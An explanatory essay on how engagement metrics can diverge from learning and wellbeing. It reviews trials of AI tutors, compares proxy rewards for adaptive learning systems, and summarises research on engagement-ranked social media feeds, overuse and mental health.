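Engagement and learner welfare can move in opposite directions. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) list several changes that tend to make practice go worse but improve later memory: spacing sessions out, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing people instead of showing them the material again. They call these desirable difficulties. In their explanation, each memory has a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, and a storage strength, which is how well the person has learned it. The higher the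 retrieval strength, the less another correct answer adds to storage strength. A learner who saw the Spanish word for "window" a minute ago will get it right and gain almost nothing, while someone who has half forgotten it has to work for the answer and gains more.

Learners can mistake ease for progress. Bjork and Bjork describe experiments in which people learned categories better from mixed practice than from practising one category at a time, but afterwards believed that the unmixed practice had worked better. Even when the experimenters told them that 90% of people do better with mixing, most concluded that they were in the other 10%. If learners can choose their own exercises or switch platforms, many will favour the version that teaches them less.

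A difficulty helps only if the learner knows enough to respond to it, and the right level differs from person to person, so harder material is not necessarily better.

Learners also have other uses for their time, so ten more minutes in the app are worthwhile only if they do more good than ten minutes of sleep, homework or conversation in Spanish. The benefit shrinks as the learner comes to know the material, as the forgetting curve that Zhai and colleagues use for their tutor shows. If a word has a half-life of 30 days, the chance of recalling it one day after a review is 2^(−1/30), or about 98%, so by their measure relearning it then gains 0.02. After 30 days the gain is 0.5. Reviewing also lengthens the half-life, but it is usually better to wait a while than to review a well-known word again so soon after a review.

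When most of a learner's words are in this state, the app should tell the learner to take a few days off. A learner who has reached the level they wanted should stop for good, or come back only for an occasional review. Either way, the count of daily active users falls by one, just as it does when someone gives up in frustration. The formula in Zhai and colleagues' tutor assigns little value to drilling what people already know, but the tutor has no option to end the session. It keeps picking items until the learner finishes the course or leaves. Because the formula doesn't count the learner's time against the benefit of continuing, even a tiny gain favours another item.

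### An easy exercise and a hard one

In this example with invented numbers, a learner does one exercise a day on a platform that can offer an easy one or a hard one. The easy exercise adds 1 unit of lasting skill and leaves a 90% chance that the learner returns the next day. The hard one adds 3 units and leaves an 80% chance. If the platform offers the same kind every day and the learner returns with probability *r* each time, the learner on average stays for 1/(1 − *r*) days and gains *g*/(1 − *r*) units of skill in total, where *g* is the gain per day.

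| Objective | Easy | Hard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning tomorrow | 0.9 | 0.8 | Easy |
| Expected days of use | 10 | 5 | Easy |
| Learning today | 1 | 3 | Hard |
| Total learning | 10 | 15 | Hard |

The easy exercise would produce more total learning if its return rate were above 93.3%, because 1/(1 − 0.933) is about 15, or if its rate stayed at 90% and the hard exercise's rate fell below 70%. In general, the easy exercise teaches more in the long run when the hard one multiplies the daily rate of quitting by more than it multiplies the gain. Here the hard exercise doubles quitting but triples the gain, so it teaches more in total. Von Ahn's argument for playful lessons describes the opposite case, in which learners learn slightly less per hour but study for many more hours. Both cases are possible, but a system that optimises for engagement picks the easy exercise in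 both, because its objective doesn't include learning gains.

There is some evidence that real learners face a similar trade-off. In *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, Lomas, Patel and colleagues found that people played an online number-line game for longer when it was easier, but that the easiest targets were associated with slower learning.

The easy exercise looks worse once the learner's time is counted. Suppose the time spent on each day's session is worth 0.8 units to the learner. The easy exercise then yields a net 0.2 a day, or 2 in all, and the hard one yields 2.2 a day, or 11 in all. The easy exercise would now need a return rate above 98% to beat the hard one. The hard exercise would be better even if nobody returned after the first day, since one day of it is worth 2.2. If the time were worth 1.2 units, the learner would lose 0.2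 on every day of easy practice, and the platform would do more harm the longer it kept people on easy exercises.

A platform can also choose between the easy and hard exercises again each day. Let *V* be the amount the learner will go on to learn if they return tomorrow. In the formula that Zhai and colleagues use, the easy exercise is worth 1 + 0.9*V* today and the hard one 3 + 0.8*V*, so the easy one is better when *V* is above 20. That may well be true for a beginner with a good course ahead, which is a good reason to make first lessons easy. For someone near the end of the course, *V* is small and the hard exercise is better.

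### Better metrics

If counting returns is the problem, a platform could optimise something else. Several alternatives exist, and each fixes a real fault.

Testing learners a month after practice avoids confusing performance with learning, because quick answers that they soon forget no longer earn a reward. However, people who have quit don't usually take the test. If half of 100 learners would score 80 and half 40, the average is 60. If a new design drives away 30 of the weaker ones, the average rises to about 69, although nobody has learned anything more. A platform can correct for this by following up the people who left, at some expense. It is harder to stop a system from training whatever raises test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that when a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores go up but become a poorer measure of what else the students can do. Results that arrive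 after a month are also slow feedback for an algorithm that chooses exercises every few seconds.

Some designers therefore reward suitable difficulty, which a system can score at once. The tutor in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) earns its reward by matching each problem to the student's current skill. Its designers considered rewarding final skill alone, but thought this would miss whether students were engaged and found the problems challenging yet rewarding. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a right answer earns more the harder the exercise was. For a learner of ability *x* and an exercise of difficulty *a*, the expected reward is

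(a − a_min) × 1 / (1 + e^(a − x)),

where a_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise. This removes the incentive to serve easy wins. But for a learner who has an even chance on the easiest exercise, the formula is highest at an exercise where the chance of success is only 22%. For a learner four units above the easiest exercise, the figure is 69%. The weakest learners would fail almost four times in five, which may be just the sort of difficulty that Bjork and Bjork consider undesirable. The paper itself says the reward does not directly measure learning gains.

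A platform could instead reward good teaching, as experts define it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tried this with a language model that plans lessons. They used theories of learning to build an index that scored each choice in a five-activity plan by how well it suited a description of the learner, then trained the model to raise the score. On the 30 cases with the weakest plans, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating of the same cases by 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The description of the learner stayed fixed through all five activities, as if the learner had learned nothing from them, so the best-scoring plan repeated the best choices five times. The trained model did this in every case.

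The trained model also gave vaguer explanations, which may account for some of the drop. Before training, the educators' ratings had no relation to the index, but they had rated nearly everything 4 or 5, so a relation would have been hard to detect. The experiment is good evidence that training on the index made the plans worse, but weaker evidence that the index was a good measure in the first place.

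Educators' ratings are themselves a proxy for learning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared language models' assessments of classroom teaching with expert ratings and with students' learning gains. Models that agreed more with the experts did not track learning gains correspondingly better, and in many cases their assessments were more negatively associated with those gains.

Surveys can detect a different problem, overuse, because people can report that they stayed longer than they wanted. In the two-selves model, overuse is the gap between actual and wanted use. But few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with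 real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers also change with the wording, and people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, which needs far less data than optimising for survey answers.

Surveys have an extra weakness in education because learners may misjudge what they learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, physics students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, felt they learned more from active sessions, perhaps because they had more experience judging their own learning.

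Weighted rewards combine several measures, as CK-12's mix of second attempts and estimated ability does, so that a design can't win on one alone. The weights are hard to choose. In the invented example, let the score be the learning gain plus *w* times the chance of returning. The easy exercise wins when *w* is above 20, the same threshold as for *V*. The right weight on returning is therefore how much the learner will go on to learn after returning. That amount differs between learners and falls as the course runs out, so one fixed weight will be wrong for many of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms struggle to find even the weights that maximise retention, because this takes many large, long experiments. A weighted sum also allows a big enough rise in engagement to make up for any loss of learning. A guardrail metric prevents this if the learning measure it protects is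 sound.

A company can also keep an imperfect proxy but limit the decisions it is used for. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a model that predicts engagement with conversational AI, measured partly by whether a user returns within six hours. The paper states that this target is not user welfare, and the model is used only to choose which candidate versions enter live experiments, never to decide what to release. Even this limited use can harm users, because the model may rule out a version that would have helped them before anyone has tested it.

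## What studies of learning platforms show

Many tests of AI tutors don't measure learning, so they can't show whether it rises with use and satisfaction. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) looked at ten recent computational linguistics papers that tested language-model tutors with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned. Better evidence comes from logs of what students do with a tutor, and the best comes from trials that end with a test students take on their own.

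### What students do with a tutor

Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations between university students and five AI tools. Four were optional tutors that guided students with questions and hints. The fifth was an unrestricted assistant that students in a computer science course could use for all their coursework. A language model scored the students' messages in several ways. Conversation length made up 40% of the engagement score, and the rest came from follow-up questions, references to earlier points and acknowledgements such as "I see". The learning orientation score was roughly the share of messages that explored how or why something works instead of asking for an answer.

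With the unrestricted assistant, 92% of conversations were mainly requests for answers and 2% were exploratory, compared with 66.5% and 15.5% with the guided tutors. The unrestricted assistant still had a slightly higher engagement score, 0.71 against an average of 0.69.

| Tool | Engagement | Learning orientation | Resistance to hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry tutor, gives answers when pressed | 35 | 33 | 16 |
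| Molecular biology tutor, strict questioning | 72 | 38 | 33 |
| Practice with past exam questions | 67 | 13 | 27 |
| Reflection on progress in data science | 70 | 34 | 16 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 71 | 15 | 22 |

The difference in engagement looks unreliable. Two of the guided tutors scored within a point of the unrestricted assistant, and the four guided scores average 61 rather than 69 if each tool counts equally. The difference in what students asked for is much larger, but it doesn't prove that they learned less. The exam-practice tool had the lowest learning orientation because it only set questions and gave feedback, which can be a good way to study. The courses and assignments also differed, and nobody tested what the students had learned.

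The two biology tutors allow a fairer comparison because the same students used both in one course. Conversations with the strict tutor averaged 14.5 messages, compared with 9.0 for the flexible one, and its engagement score was twice as high. But students also resisted its hints twice as much, by demanding the answer or sidestepping the question. Some of the extra messages may have been attempts to get the answer, which an engagement metric counts the same way as work. However, the strict tutor came later in the semester, when students may have been more tired and rushed.

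Nearly 60% of the semester's use of the strict tutor fell in one exam week. Students used the unrestricted assistant much more evenly, but mostly to get answers. A company that judged these tools by steady use would therefore prefer the unrestricted assistant.

Logs from a platform for practising the TOEIC, an English test, show a similar difference between persistence and accuracy. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) divided each of about 5,000 active learners' histories in half. They sorted the learners into five groups by how they studied in the first half, such as how often they watched videos or revised their answers. These groups explained 10.6% of the variation in whether learners stayed active across later sessions, but only 0.3% of the variation in how accurately they later answered new questions without help, which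 could easily be due to chance. Grouping learners by amount of practice instead explained 0.1% of the variation in accuracy.

Practice may still be useful, since learners who practised more may have started from a lower level. Lyu and colleagues also measured accuracy on just 20 questions per learner, so chance would typically move a score by about ten percentage points. They left out about two-fifths of the learners, who had too few suitable answers, and the logs contain no outside test. But the study is good evidence against using a dashboard of study habits to judge who knows more.

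### Satisfaction and effort

Kobler and colleagues also scored 100 conversations in which students learning to write in English had rated ChatGPT's replies. The ratings did not correlate significantly with any of the measures, and the correlation with learning orientation was −0.02. A sample of 100 can't rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Still, training a tutor to earn high ratings from these students would have given it little extra reward for encouraging them to explore.

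Randomised trials give stronger evidence that satisfaction and effort can diverge. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials in an online master's course on programming for data science. Students could ask for an AI-generated hint when their program failed, and the researchers varied what students had to think about before or after getting it.

In the first trial, 33 students completed at least one exchange. Students asked to reflect before getting a hint rated 54% of hints as helpful, compared with 61% among students who got hints without questions. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance.

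The second trial had 64 such students, who all had to reflect first. One group had to say what the bug might be, and the other also had to say how it affected the program and how they might fix it. Students who got the longer prompt were more likely to suggest a fix but gave the hints lower ratings, and both differences were statistically significant. The two groups were about equally likely to solve the problem on their next attempt. A designer who considered only ratings and immediate success would therefore drop the longer prompt.

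The evidence from the ratings is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.017 suggests, because the test appears to treat the 381 ratings as independent, although they came from at most 64 students. Choi and colleagues measured the quality of the reflections, not what students remembered. Almost everyone eventually got full marks on most assignments, so marks could not show whether the extra thinking helped.

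### Tests without the software

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025 and summarised in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. This is direct evidence that success inside a product can rise while learning falls. The finding concerns success in practice rather than time spent or days active, so it does not show that keeping students on a platform longer would have the same effect.

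Restricting a tutor doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran a randomised experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised test performance by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor freely did better than those who first had to read on their own. The results may differ from Bastani's because Fischer's students had a text to understand, whereas Bastani's had problems that the chatbot could solve for them.

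*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee that randomly varied whether they got AI help in a maths practice program and whether they had to master each exercise before moving on. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. The mastery rule led more students to get three answers in a row right, but it did not by itself improve scores on a test a week later. Combining the two gave the most promising results, though these were only marginally significant and mostly concerned the first exercise. A company that optimised the number of questions attempted would therefore have rejected the AI help, and one that optimised runs of correct answers would have adopted the mastery rule on its own for no clear gain.

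### When students barely use the tutor

Many schools struggle to get students to use a tutor at all. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected them to complete two 30-minute sessions.

In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in each school would practise maths on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students practised during daily remedial maths sessions they already had to attend and could open Khanmigo with one click, which removed most of the usual obstacles to using it. Khanmigo gave hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades carried on as usual, often with other practice software.

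Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their maths scores rose by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term relative to the other grades, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance.

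The tutor itself probably contributed little to the gain. Adoption was high in the second year, when 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts. The gain per hour was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. The trial's main weakness is that students received the tutor and the practice together, so their effects can't be separated.

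In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, focuses on a larger gain, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimate for a student who took part throughout a year. That is reasonable to estimate, but the figure comes from the better of the two years. The same calculation for both years together gives 0.09.

Students used the AI much more in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial there with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. A randomly chosen half of the classes used a tutoring mode of Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote opening prompts, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use and got about 15. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other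 classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice as large.

Google and Fab AI conclude that students benefited more the more they used the tutor, with a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour. This adds little to the main result, because the method spreads the difference between the randomly chosen classes over the hours of use. Dividing that difference, 0.258 standard deviations, by 15 hours gives 0.017. The method assumes that every hour helps equally, so it can't show whether the fifteenth hour did any good.

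Another Gemini model classified 91.4% of conversation in the trial as building understanding or skills and 5% as seeking direct answers. Kobler and colleagues found nearly the reverse for the unrestricted assistant, although the two teams used different categories. A teacher walked around the room during the trial, which may explain some of the difference. Students shared devices, so Google and Fab AI could not check whether those who had better conversations also learned more. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. No later test measured how much of the gain lasted.

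### When a tutor replaces other study

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the learning management system, the website that holds course materials and activities, by 0.90. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. The losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

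Participation and grades fell together in this trial, which supports a link between engagement and learning, but only for engagement with the existing course. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have reduced that engagement without improving performance. A vendor that measured engagement by counting conversations with its tutor would have missed the decline. The results should be treated with caution, mainly because 30 instructors is a small number for a trial that compares sections and because final grades depend on how each instructor sets and marks the work.

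By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that learning improved at other universities, in randomised evaluations with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes and refined them using students' feedback. The researchers excluded classes that allowed AI help in exams from the analysis of learning, which avoids mistaking that help for knowledge. Age and setting may also matter. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts the losses among college students with a study that found tentative signs of gains when struggling middle school students did a little AI-powered maths practice.

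A simple formula shows how a good tutor could still lower grades. Suppose a student spends *m* hours with the tutor and learns *r* per hour, but gives up *d* hours of other study that would have taught *s* per hour. The change in learning is

r × m − s × d.

In the Sierra Leone trial, the tutor replaced ordinary lessons of the same length, so *d* equalled *m* and the gain was (r − s) × m. The 0.016 per hour is therefore how much more students learned than in an ordinary lesson, not everything they learned in that hour. A university student can drop more hours of other study than they spend with the tutor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor teaches 1.5 units an hour and other study teaches 1. A student who spends two hours with the tutor, feels well prepared and drops four hours of other study gains 3 units and loses 4, a net loss of 1. The student learns less overall, even though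 the tutor teaches more per hour, because total study time falls by two hours.

Nobody has shown that this happened in Liu's trial, but it is a risk with any learning product that makes students feel they have done enough. It can't be detected from the product's logs, because the lost hours are study time outside the product.

### Wellbeing

These studies contain very little direct evidence on wellbeing. The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials measured mathematics, and neither lists stress, sleep or guilt as an outcome. Satisfaction ratings are not a substitute for measuring wellbeing, because a learner can like an app's hints and still resent the time the app takes.

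Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports a randomised trial of AI in teaching in which students felt less motivated and found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers said that students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini, but this comes from focus groups with fewer than about 20 teachers after eight weeks with a new tool. Both results concern lessons, so they provide little evidence of how a product affects the rest of a student's life.

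Kobler and colleagues tried to detect distress from logs using a measure of "crisis mode" that combines signs such as urgent wording, capital letters, repeated questions and activity between midnight and 6 a.m. In exam periods, students' messages became 36% to 96% shorter and signs of panic became somewhat more common. Exams are the obvious cause, and the study had no comparison group of students without a tutor, so it is unclear whether having one eased or increased the pressure. Platforms could easily log late-night use, but those logs wouldn't prove that the app kept students awake.

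None of this shows whether a 10 p.m. reminder makes a fourteen-year-old sleep less, or how people feel when they lose a long streak. Interviews with families who use Duolingo address such questions more directly, but they can't establish how common a feeling is. A company that already runs A/B tests on reminders could ask a random sample of each group about sleep and guilt. Until someone does, there is no good basis for saying that these products are harmless to wellbeing, or for estimating the harm.

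### When engagement predicts learning

Engagement is a better guide to learning when the logged activity is the one students learn from. An hour of practice on Khan Academy mostly means solving problems, but the value of that hour varies. Oreopoulos and Low cite estimates by Eames and colleagues that each hour adds 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and 0.0086 in classes that turn practice efficiently into mastered skills. The number of messages to Khanmigo is a worse guide, because few of them contained any reasoning. How often the tutor appears on screen is an even worse one, since students were no more likely to write to Khanmigo after Khan Academy made it open by default in January 2026.

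The reason for the extra use also matters, because heavy users may simply be keener to begin with, as with Duolingo's seven-day streaks. Oreopoulos and Low note that the strongest results for learning platforms often come from a small group of heavy users who chose to use them, which the education writer Laurence Holt called the "5 percent problem". Finding out whether increasing use improves learning requires a trial that increases use for randomly chosen students and then tests what they have learned. The Freadom trial increased use at random but did not test learning.

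Robinson and colleagues studied human tutors who encouraged students to engage with a reading platform in American elementary schools. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the tutors raised use but not achievement. Of these experiments, this one is closest to what an engagement optimiser does, and it suggests that extra minutes may not teach as much as the minutes students were already spending. Support that also changes how students work may do better. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report large gains from an effort to improve both the amount and the quality of Khan Academy use in 83 Indian boarding schools.

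More use is also more likely to mean more learning when it doesn't displace something better. The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials met this condition by design, because students practised in lessons they would have attended anyway.

Even in a well-run class, students who put in the same hours can gain very different amounts, and a platform that counted only hours would miss the difference. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of maths skill a student had at the start. By a rough calculation, an average student gained about 0.26 standard deviations, and a student who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06.

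## Evidence of harm from engagement-maximising recommender systems

Experiments on social media can fill part of this gap. Researchers have tested its effects on mood and self-control with tens of thousands of people, and its feeds run on the same loop of logging, predicting and choosing. Critics of these feeds tend to claim that ranking by engagement selects posts people would not choose on reflection, keeps them scrolling for longer than they want, and damages their mental health. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a feed can annoy people without keeping them up late, or show someone an hour more of cooking videos than they wanted without otherwise harming them.

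Some studies change only the ranking. Others take away the whole product, including its messages, photographs, notifications and advertisements, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

### What engagement ranking selects

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, chose posts by predicting ten kinds of response, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It combined the predictions into a score,

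score = Σ w_k × p_k,

where p_k is the probability of response *k* and w_k is the weight Twitter gave it. The weights that Twitter published that April counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. A reply may express thanks or fury, and the formula gives both the same credit. Twitter also set large negative weights on reports and requests to see less of something, so the formula took some account of dislike, but users rarely send such signals.

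In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested what this kind of ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because the same people judged both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

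| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
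| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence of whether users want what the algorithm picks. Users preferred the newest political tweets from accounts they followed to the political tweets the algorithm picked, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's picks. The claim that engagement ranking selects unwanted posts therefore holds for political tweets on Twitter but not for the feed as a whole. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so a company that measured only time would have missed the problem with political tweets.

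Milli and colleagues found that tweets the algorithm selected made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey, which were happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected readers to be happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings, pleasant or not.

The team also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what people said they wanted instead of by clicks. It contained less anger and more happiness, but it was more one-sided, with fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed most of this problem. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

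The audit covers each user at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm partly affects the newest tweets too. People follow accounts that it has shown them, and authors learn to write what it promotes.

Evidence from longer experiments is mixed on whether algorithmic ranking changes users' attitudes. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. The users spent less time on both platforms, but their feelings about the opposing party didn't detectably change. Newest-first feeds also contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset any benefit of dropping the algorithm.

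Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more selectively in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down. This shifted participants' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is good evidence that the order of a feed can influence its readers. But the experiment didn't compare engagement ranking with an alternative, so it supports only part of the case against engagement ranking.

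### Overuse

People overuse a platform when they use it more than they would choose to if they were thinking ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this excess to the impulsive self. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured something close to it in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

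The experiment paid a randomly chosen group to cut their use for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes below over the three weeks after that. The payments alone would not explain this lasting reduction, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming, so that using them less today makes people want them less tomorrow.

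Another randomly assigned group received a tool for limiting their own future use, but were not paid to use it. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a tool, so the result shows that many people expect to use these apps more than they want to and will act to prevent it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The 16% is a more direct measurement but probably too low, since people could set loose limits and didn't fully foresee their own behaviour. The 31% estimate corrects for this but depends on the model's assumptions. Participants also volunteered in response to advertisements in spring 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for everyone.

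The experiment doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. A web browser has no engagement ranking, and a message from a friend can also draw someone back to an app. Guess and colleagues did isolate the ranking and found that it increased time spent, but people may be glad to have spent that extra time. To find out whether ranking causes overuse, a platform could randomly vary both the ranking and access to the limit tool. If the tool cut use by 25 minutes a day among people with engagement ranking and by 15 among people with newest-first feeds, the ranking would account for about ten minutes a day of unwanted use, at least of the kind people try to limit.

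### Mental health

In the largest experiments on mental health, researchers pay people to leave a platform. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts. A random group stayed off for six weeks, and the others for only the first week. The team then asked both groups how happy, depressed and anxious they felt.

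*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that six weeks off Facebook improved users' combined emotional state score by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. An earlier Facebook experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks.

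These studies randomly assigned people to leave social media, so the results can't be due to unhappy people using it more. However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, which could exaggerate the benefit. All participants had agreed to leave for a while, so the studies exclude people who could not face leaving. They also include no children.

Each participant left a platform that most of their friends still used. Quitting alone may help less than a change that applies to everyone, because the person who quits also misses invitations and news. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could study a change across whole colleges because Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they matched its arrival dates with national surveys of student health. The basic calculation is

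effect = (after − before, at colleges that got Facebook) − (after − before, at colleges still without it).

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of anything that affected all students in those years, such as a general rise in anxiety. The calculation assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same trend at both sets of colleges. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The evidence suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were the cause.

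That result provides little evidence about recommender systems, because Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, near the end of the staged opening. For most of the period, students visited each other's profiles on a site with no engagement-ranked feed, so a social network can apparently harm mental health without one. The deactivation experiments studied platforms that had such feeds, but deactivation removed access to the whole platform as well as the feed.

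Evidence that the ranking itself harms mental health is therefore much weaker than evidence that it affects what people see or how long they stay. The audit of Twitter comes closest to showing such harm, with increases of 0.09 standard deviations in sadness and 0.12 in anxiety. But users reported these feelings about individual tweets during a survey, and nobody knows whether the feelings last.

### Small effects and reverse causation

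Average effects of 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations are small, as sceptics point out, but they can still matter for people near a threshold. Suppose students' mental health follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10% need help. If the whole curve shifts by 0.085 standard deviations in the wrong direction, about 11.6% will need help, or 16 more students in every thousand. Most students wouldn't feel any different, but a college counselling service would notice the 16% rise in demand.

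An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. If all of the 0.060 improvement from leaving Facebook came from one user in ten, those users would improve by 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect. This is possible but hasn't been shown, and the differences by age and sex only hint at it. The averages seem to rule out severe harm to the typical adult user over several weeks, but not severe harm to a minority.

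Reverse causation is a serious problem for surveys that compare heavy and light users. Teenagers who feel low may go online for distraction or company, in which case heavy users will be unhappier even if the platform did not cause it. Shopping presents a similar problem. Flayelle, Billieux and colleagues report in a review for Nature Reviews Psychology that excessive online shopping is associated with more severe compulsive buying than shopping in person is. Online shops may make the compulsion worse, or people with the worst compulsion may prefer shops that are always open.

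The best reply to this objection is to rely on studies designed to avoid the problem. The deactivation experiments randomly assigned who stayed away for longer. The college study relied mostly on the timing of Facebook's arrival, which a student's mood could not affect. Both designs find harm, but less than many comparisons of heavy and light users suggest, so unhappy people's heavier use probably accounts for some of those larger differences. The two directions of causation can also reinforce each other, if unhappiness leads to more use and more use to greater unhappiness.

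### The dispute over "addiction"

Two recent European Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Commission had already applied the idea under existing law in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement action to focus on a platform's harmful architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition.

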